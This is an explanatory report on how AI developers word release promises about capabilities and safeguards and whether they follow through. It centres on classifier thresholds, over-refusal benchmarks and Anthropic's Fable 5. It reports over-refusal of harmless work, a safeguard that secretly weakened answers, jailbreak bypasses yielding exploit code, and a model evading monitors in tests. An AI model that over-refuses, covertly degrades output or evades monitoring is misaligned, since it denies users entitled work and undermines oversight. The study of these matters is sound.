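# Whether AI developers keep the promises they make at release about capabilities and safeguards

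## How safeguards limit a released model, and what they cost ordinary users

When companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release a new AI model, they publish a description of what it can do. For the most capable models, the announcement usually also covers safeguards, because many of the new abilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help people repair or exploit them. The company therefore holds some abilities back, and often says it will loosen the safeguards or widen access soon. A release claim is a statement made at launch about what a model can do, how the developer protects it, or what will improve and when. Follow-through is what the developer did about a promise after launch. Judging follow-through takes some knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a developer can keep a promise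 to reduce false alarms in several ways, one of which lets more harm through.

### What a user receives

A released model has learned in training to decline certain requests. The developer also runs safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge potentially harmful. After a block, the user may get a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to that model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice.

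Developers can give different people the same underlying model with different safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same model as Fable 5 but has fewer restrictions, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In arrangements like this, called trusted access, the developer vets users and then removes some of the safeguards for them. A launch announcement can therefore describe a model's abilities accurately even though most customers can use only some of them.

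Developers usually explain the safeguards in a system card, which reports a model's capability and safety tests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises several developers' recent risk assessments. Anthropic put strict protections on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known kinds of biological weapon. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level but still added safeguards as a precaution. Each company wrote its own scale, so the labels are not equivalent.

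It is hard for users to tell which part of a system blocked their request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) separates three layers: a classifier that stops the request before or during the answer, a refusal written by the model itself, and a filter on the finished output. The distinction matters for promises because a developer can replace a classifier without changing the model. The same question can then get a different response from one week to the next, even though the model's name and weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same.

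### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system blocks the request. A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

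Developers choose the threshold partly for commercial reasons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study by Anthropic's safeguards team, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within limits set in advance. One of these limits, on false alarms, allowed at most half a percentage point of extra blocks on a public set of ordinary multi-turn conversations.

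Anthropic had the opposite priorities for Fable 5. It set the classifiers to block a band of requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, and made this band much larger than in any earlier launch. Part of the purpose is to absorb mistakes. A trick that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the probably harmless material inside the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. The margin also blocks legitimate questions, and the company said at the time that it expected the people asking them to be frustrated.

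Safeguards block more ordinary users than a classifier's accuracy would suggest, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose users send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 99 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones. About 95% of its 2,097 flags will be false.

If the developer then cuts the false-positive rate by 85%, from 2% to 0.3%, nearly 1,700 harmless requests that the system used to block now get through. About 300 false flags remain beside the same 99 correct ones, so about 75% of the flags are still false. The false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1% for false flags to become the minority. The developer can therefore truthfully announce an 85% improvement while users still regularly complain that their harmless requests are blocked.

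The unit of measurement can change the fallback rate (the share of requests, or of sessions, in which a fallback occurs) just as much, so a rate reported without its unit cannot be compared with others. Suppose the system flags 0.25% of requests, each independently, and a session contains 20 requests. The chance that a session passes without a flag is 0.9975 to the 20th power, or about 95.1%, so the fallback rate is 0.25% of requests but about 4.9% of sessions. Real flags are not independent, because someone who asks one question about viruses tends to ask another. If the flags were concentrated in sessions where every request was flagged, only 0.25% of sessions would be affected, but those users would find the model useless for their work.

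### Three ways to block fewer harmless requests

A developer that has promised fewer false positives can train a more accurate classifier, move the threshold, or narrow the definition of what is forbidden. The table continues the example of 100,000 requests. Its last row assumes, for illustration, that moving the threshold lowers the catch rate from 99% to 90%.

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
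|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 99 | 1 | 1,998 |
| More accurate classifier | 99 | 1 | 300 |
| Same classifier, moved threshold | 90 | 10 | 300 |

Either change could be reported as 85% fewer false positives, but one has no downside while the other lets through ten times as many harmful requests. Ordinary users cannot tell which change was made, because they notice only that the model has stopped refusing them.

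Narrowing the definition is harder to evaluate. The developer decides that a topic it used to block, such as interpreting blood tests, is acceptable, and retrains the classifier to allow it. Whether this reduces safety depends on whether the topic was harmless. Anthropic faces such decisions in cybersecurity, where it sorts requests into four categories. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits. It intends to allow benign uses, such as debugging. Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, falls largely in the safety margin. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so the rule forbids less as competing models improve, even if its wording stays the same.

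*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to draw the line, by rating each request on five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how much damage could follow, how much it helps defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. Such a scheme at least makes a change of definition visible, because an outsider can ask which rating changed.

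The definition of a false positive also determines which blocked requests count as errors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as the classifier flagging content that the company does not intend to block. The company does intend to block dual-use research, so blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about growing a virus does not count as a false positive, even though the request is harmless. Under this definition, a developer could eliminate false positives and still turn away most professional biologists.

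In the biology update, the three methods are hard to separate. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. It describes the result both as a boundary that has moved and as a classifier that is better at telling benign from dual-use questions. The reported drop of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks reflects all of these changes together. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but that doesn't show how much of the drop was achieved without missing more harmful content. Measuring that would require figures for how much harmful content each version missed.

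### The Constitutional Classifiers experiments

Two studies by Anthropic researchers measure both how well safeguards limit a model and how much they affect ordinary users. In the earlier one, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate large numbers of example requests and answers from it. They trained two classifiers on these examples, one that checks the user's request and another that checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

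Anthropic's researchers first built a prototype safeguard meant to be as hard to defeat as possible, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Then they invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody obtained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the researchers called impractical.

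A later version had much smaller drawbacks. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With the classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of a collection of automated attacks, including methods absent from the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% without them.

The fall from 44% to 0.38% combines all three ways of reducing false positives, so it doesn't measure engineering progress alone. The team made the classifiers more accurate with more and better training data, recalibrated the thresholds, and narrowed the target to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject matter, the rate was about 1.74%, so the narrower target probably accounts for a good part of the final drop. There is also a gap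 in the safety evidence, because people spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with the 0.38% rate faced automated tests.

The average also hides which users are most affected. Nearly all conversations on a general chat service have nothing to do with chemistry, so a classifier for chemical weapons doesn't block them. On 1,000 chemistry-related requests from real users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on multiple-choice chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Someone doing advanced chemistry thus met a false alarm on about one question in four, while the average over all traffic stayed below half a percent. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers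 made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, and they attributed the errors to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material. Fable 5's refusals seem to be similarly concentrated in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused ordinary exam and diagnosis questions at rates well above the session average Anthropic had published.

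Another experiment in the 2025 study helps explain why rewriting the rules can benefit both users and safety. When the team added examples generated from the list of permitted topics to a general pool of harmless training text, the classifiers' robustness improved by over 40%. The likely reason is that a classifier that has seen many harmless chemistry questions gives them low scores, so the developer can set a stricter threshold and catch more attacks without exceeding its limit on false alarms.

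The successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tackled weaknesses that came from reading requests and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking text, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. The study replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the request. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so the study split the screening into two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small calculation on the signals the model already produces internally while answering. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

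| System in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Computing cost (earlier classifiers = 100) | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost column compares the classifier systems with one another, not with the cost of running the model. If the earlier classifiers still added about 24% to that cost, the final system would add less than 1%, but this is only a rough estimate because the two generations differ considerably.

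Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, but the first counts queries and the second counts conversations. The studies also used traffic from different models and different lists of forbidden content, so the sevenfold difference may not reflect an equal improvement for users. In a closer comparison from their own table, refusals fall by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, though both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Most of the gain was in lower compute use and greater robustness.

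The robustness figures also call for some caution. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious bypass of the final system. A bypass counted as serious if it answered more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One event is too few to support a reliable rate. The team also changed the bounty terms and the questions partway through the series, and expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The experiments do show that the trade-off can be improved, since the final system beat the earlier classifiers on cost, bypasses and refusals at once. It is therefore possible for a developer to keep a promise of both better safeguards and fewer false alarms.

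### What benchmarks of over-refusal measure

Outside researchers cannot see a developer's traffic, so they send models fixed sets of harmless but suspicious-looking questions and count the refusals. In August 2026, Jordan ran ten public test sets, 7,664 prompts in all, on six commercial models. The older sets are now barely informative. On XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts containing alarming words, the models themselves refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. A developer could truthfully report almost no over-refusal by choosing the older test.

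Counting only the refusals that a model writes can make it look more permissive than it is. In the same data, Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals across the whole collection, and its input classifier blocked another 794 requests, 517 of them from sets that other researchers had labelled harmless. Two of the other models had no input-classifier blocks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Opus 5 wrote refusals to 59.7%, the lowest share of the six models and far below the 98.4% of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier blocked another 34.6%, which brings the Opus 5 total to about 94%.

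The effect of safeguards on ordinary users is clearest in biology, where testers have paired dangerous questions with similar harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues had specialists write 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer, and put each prompt to 52 models ten times. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the models that most often refused the dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts and answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% and answered 78.7%. Their errors clustered in topics close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, as expected if a model refuses with a wide safety margin. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the dangerous prompts, so it was unlikely to refuse many harmless ones by mistake.

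Other evidence suggests that this tradeoff between safety and usefulness is not fixed. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without external classifiers. The rate at which a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate at which it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in a test and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B made each error less than 1% of the time. Moving a single classifier's threshold always trades one error for the other, but some systems are better than others at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have improved in this way in 2026, when its refusals of dangerous prompts in *BioTIER* rose from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks and the rate at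 which it answered harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. The test could have missed some loss of usefulness, because it had only 144 harmless prompts and most of them were easy for most models.

A model's overall refusal rate doesn't show whether it distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones or simply refuses often. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three prompts that ask for the same protein-design task and differ only in the target: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, or one from a toxin or tightly regulated organism. The refusal rates of 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%. *RefusalBench* also scores each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 scored best, with a gap of 79 percentage points, although it ranked only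 seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 65% smaller than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at recognising the dangerous targets, so its additional refusals were of harmless work. A weakness of this measure is that a model scores better by refusing every request about a dangerous target, even though designing a protein that binds to a toxin may well be research on an antidote.

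Cybersecurity defenders run into the same problem because of the words they use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests from a sanctioned competition in which every participant was defending a system. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning but milder wording. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated research pipeline often cannot, and Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any one step ends the whole run. Falling back to a weaker model may keep the pipeline going, but the user then needs to know which part of the work that model did.

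## How developers describe capability and safeguards at release

Four releases between June and October 2026 show how companies word their announcements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. OpenAI published a safety post about GPT-6 Astra on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. On 23 October the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model. An announcement is reliable evidence of what a company said that day, but much weaker evidence of how the model behaves, because the company usually chose the tests, ran them and picked the results to print.

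### Which version the scores describe

All four companies placed their model at or near the front of the field. Anthropic called Fable 5 state of the art on nearly every benchmark it had tried. OpenAI reported in its main launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, against 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot wrote on its Kimi blog that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of Astra at 58.2% and behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

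These claims can be true together because no model leads on every benchmark. Argon led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's charts. The companies also set the rules for the comparison. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found from the footnotes to Moonshot's post that rivals' scores came from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and Moonshot's own runs. On one test of financial analysis, Moonshot gave rivals zero for any run in which the model looked up the answers online. Maier thought the rule reasonable but pointed out that Moonshot benefited from applying it.

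The published score may also belong to a version that customers cannot use. Anthropic's benchmark table combines Fable 5 with the restricted Mythos 5 and gives the higher of their two scores. This hardly matters on most tests, since the two perform alike unless a classifier intervenes. It matters a great deal in cybersecurity, because Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when the classifiers were blocking responses.

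The same applies to much of the science in the Fable 5 announcement. Anthropic reported that its protein designers had worked about ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5, and that its scientists had preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of older models about 80% of the time in blind comparisons. But at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who subscribed because of these results would mostly have received answers from the older model. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the announcement, but several paragraphs apart.

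OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It found that Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A note to the results says they were obtained with access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, and not with the version that ordinary customers get.

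### Blocking, vetting and staging

Fable 5 relies mainly on classifiers that block misuse at the point of use. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

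Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", though it said they triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. It wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, even with safeguards that were too broad, rather than hold it back until the classifiers were more precise. Its promise to refine the classifiers later was therefore part of its case for releasing the model in June.

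OpenAI also blocks at the point of use, but it put more of its effort into training the model to refuse. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate monitoring system follows the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task partway. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task stops if it runs through the API, which connects developers' own software to the model.

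Neither of OpenAI's two safety posts estimates how often these interruptions happen, whereas Anthropic gave a figure of 5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, claims that Astra is better than its predecessor at handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals, but gives no figure for either. The company was more open about monitoring. It disclosed that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor, and that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so.

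Through trusted access, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its partners in Project Glasswing, who defend critical software. It planned to do the same with the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of life scientists, while leaving their cybersecurity safeguards on. OpenAI also uses vetting to tighten safeguards, giving accounts that it considers higher-risk a model that refuses more. Vetting disadvantages people the company does not select. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of high-priority defenders, so an independent security researcher would probably find it harder to qualify.

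Google went furthest in staging the release. Outside the company, only Fairwind members could use Argon at first. These members, more than 650 organisations by then, received a version without the cybersecurity guardrails so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool. Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Everyone else had no access to Argon, so false positives were not yet an issue for them. Google was still strengthening the safeguards that a wider release would need.

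OpenAI also released Astra in stages. Most paying customers had to wait days, while access for advanced cybersecurity work went first to a small group of testers, with no set date for others. Anthropic staged Fable 5 on its subscription plans too, but it did so because it expected very high demand and was unsure it had enough computing capacity. That kind of delay is unrelated to safety, and a company can end it by getting more computers.

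### Removing material from training

Blocking and vetting depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone can run a copy without classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

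During training, Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier explains that the company traced this to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot then removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

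It then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results, all of them Moonshot's own:

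| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19% in the released version, though it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier considers the result more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests, but values the comparison because developers rarely publish one.

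Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By that standard the removal made a difference, because the unmodified version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test and the released version does not. The company also said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Like Fable 5's rule on finding vulnerabilities, this standard loosens as competing models improve.

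This method hinders defenders as well as attackers, because a defender often has to build a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. Moonshot cannot restore the ability for selected users by switching off a classifier, but anyone with the weights and suitable data could probably train some of it back in.

### The words about timing

Anthropic made the most promises of the four, and its wording varied by subject. It was "working to" reduce false positives "as quickly as we can", "hoped" to narrow the safeguards "as soon as possible", and "intended" to expand access to Mythos 5 "soon". It was firmer about biology, where it said some biomedical researchers and companies "will be able to" join the trusted access programme "in the coming weeks". Only the subscription terms had calendar dates. Subscribers would have Fable 5 at no extra cost through 22 June and would need to buy usage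 credits from 23 June. Anthropic aimed to restore the model to the plans when capacity allowed, "as quickly as we can".

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it planned to make Astra available "soon", and the first customers had it two days later. They were organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At launch, the company said the model would reach all paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI was less definite about the safeguards. It expected them to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and planned to "keep calibrating" them, but didn't say how much friction it intended.

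The summary of Google's announcement *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the model as "rolling out soon". Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, also wrote that capabilities at this level require "a phased approach", a phrase that does not specify how many phases there are or when each begins. Moonshot, by contrast, promised the full weights of K3.1 Pro "by Nov 4".

### Which promises can fail

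Outsiders can test a promise if it has a date and a result they are able to measure. The table lists examples from the four releases, from easiest to hardest to test.

| Promise | Date | Measurable result | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro: full weights "by Nov 4" | Yes | The weights are available or not | Anyone |
| Fable 5: on subscription plans through 22 June | Yes | Subscribers have access or not | Subscribers |
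| Fable 5: notice of changes to subscription access "ahead of time" | Before each change | Notice came first or not | Subscribers |
| Astra: for all paying users "over the coming days" | Approximate | Customers have access or not | Customers |
| Mythos 5: some biomedical researchers "in the coming weeks" | Approximate | Some have joined or not | Participants |
| Argon: "rolling out soon" | No | Customers have access or not | Customers |
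| Fable 5 and Mythos 5: customer data deleted after 30 days "in almost all cases" | Yes | Share of data deleted on time | Nobody without access to Anthropic's systems |
| Fable 5: fewer false positives "as quickly as we can" | No | No target | Testers, in part |
| Astra: "keep calibrating" the safeguards | No | No target | Nobody |

Moonshot's promise is the clearest, because on 5 November anyone could look for the weights and see whether the company had kept it. Anthropic's subscription promise is nearly as clear, but the company reserved the right to extend the free period, so only an early withdrawal would have broken it. OpenAI gave an approximate date, so no particular day marks the point of failure, but most people would say it had broken its promise if paying users were still waiting for Astra a month later. The promise to biomedical researchers also has a rough date, but it is easy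 to keep, because two or three participants would satisfy the word "some".

The data deletion promise has a precise period and a measurable result, but outsiders still cannot test it. They also cannot test many of the figures in the announcements. Only Anthropic has the traffic behind its 5% of sessions, and only OpenAI has the results behind its 91.5%. Outsiders can download the K3.1 Pro weights and test them on their own exploit tasks, but they cannot check how much the removal achieved, because that requires comparing the weights with a version that Moonshot has not released.

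In practice, no one could show that Anthropic had broken its promise to reduce false positives "as quickly as we can". A critic would have to prove that the company could have moved faster, which depends on its staffing, research and knowledge of attacks. Any reduction would count as progress, and a year without one could mean that the problem is hard. Anthropic also decides which blocks count as errors. Outside testers can send the same harmless questions every month and see whether the model answers more of them, but the promise sets no target for judging the improvement. OpenAI's remark about friction has the same problem.

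In these texts, the definite promises are about who receives the model and when. Biologists and security researchers most want to know about the loosening of safeguards, but neither Anthropic's launch post nor OpenAI's two safety posts give a date or target for it. Wording without a date or target is probably also harder for a regulator or court to enforce.

Untestable promises can still be sincere, and companies act on some of them. When Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all users eventually, if it could develop strong enough safeguards. It set no date, and Anthropic itself would judge whether the safeguards were strong enough. Fable 5 followed about two months later.

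### Why developers avoid dates

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe conditions in these posts that would make a date hard to keep, though neither argues against setting dates. One such condition is that safety research is unpredictable. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back a large training run for future Astra versions longer, until new security requirements were in place on 28 August. If OpenAI had announced a release date before the incident, it would have had to miss the date or do less of this work.

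Anthropic expected criminals to put sustained effort into getting past Fable 5's safeguards because the blocked abilities are worth money. It thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them widely. A company with that aim has good reason not to commit to a date for loosening a classifier, since someone may find a new attack the week before. Attackers would also know when to try again if the company announced a date.

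Government decisions can also affect timing. Anthropic planned to expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government, and Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process for access to models before release, as Riley reported. A company cannot promise a date that depends on someone else's decision. But this reason does not apply to Anthropic's promise of fewer false positives, which the company did not tie to any outside review.

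Moonshot could set a date for publishing the weights because the model was already running in its own products, and publishing mostly meant uploading them. A company can't know in advance when research to make a classifier more precise will succeed, so it has reason not to promise a particular result by a particular date. It could still promise to publish its false-positive rate every month, measured the same way each time, whether or not the rate has improved. Neither Anthropic's launch post nor OpenAI's safety posts include such a commitment.

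## What Anthropic promised for Claude Fable 5 and what followed

Anthropic set no date or target for loosening Fable 5's safeguards, but it published dated updates over the next five months, so its follow-through is easier to trace than most. Between June and November 2026, the company made a hidden safeguard visible, took the model offline for 19 days, brought it back with a stricter classifier, relaxed the biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and replaced the model twice. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic. They are good evidence of what it did and when, but weaker evidence of how much users gained.

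### The hidden safeguard

In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to Claude Opus 4.8. In the 319-page system card, the company disclosed another safeguard, which applied to requests for help developing frontier AI. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but the system deliberately made the answers less effective without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

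Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains why the company restricted this work. Anthropic worried that Claude could help other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, but a technical safeguard would also hinder people who ignored the terms. The restriction covered a narrow range of work, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that spread training across many machines. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

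Anthropic had also said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. The hidden safeguard deliberately weakened some answers without triggering a fallback, so sessions containing those answers would have counted towards the 95%. There were probably too few such sessions to change average performance, but the AI researchers in them had no way of knowing that they were getting less than the full model.

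Critics objected within hours. By 10 June Anthropic had told Goldman's magazine, Fortune, that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised, said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The system card's changelog dates the change to 11 June, two days after launch. From then on, flagged requests about frontier AI development went to an Opus model, like flagged requests on other subjects.

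Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. It could probably act so fast because Fable 5 already had a visible fallback that the company could extend to this subject. When Anthropic changed the safeguard, it also rewrote the description of it throughout the system card, and kept context about the first version only in a section on the model's welfare. Anyone who wants to know exactly what the company disclosed on 9 June now needs an old copy of the card or the press reports from that week.

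### Suspension and a stricter classifier

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals immediately, including those inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass had exposed a borderline ability that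 attackers could already get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon could repeat the comparison.

The company trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though that figure covers one known method and not attacks in general. Anthropic announced the classifier three weeks after promising fewer false positives, but the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many more.

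The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. In its launch post, Anthropic had mentioned the US government only in connection with Mythos 5. After June, customers had reason to think that any promise about Fable's availability also depended on government officials.

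Subscribers got less access to Fable 5 than Anthropic had offered. At launch, Anthropic included the model in their plans at no extra cost for 14 days, through 22 June. They had it for a little over three days before the suspension. Anthropic included it again for seven days from 1 July and let them spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it. After 7 July they needed usage credits to use it. Anthropic had also promised to announce changes to these terms in advance, but an order with immediate effect made that impossible.

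Some users thought the model that returned in July was less capable than the one they had used in June. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts that the weights were the same and that an outside re-test traced the difference to a classifier that sent the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The biology update of 7 August

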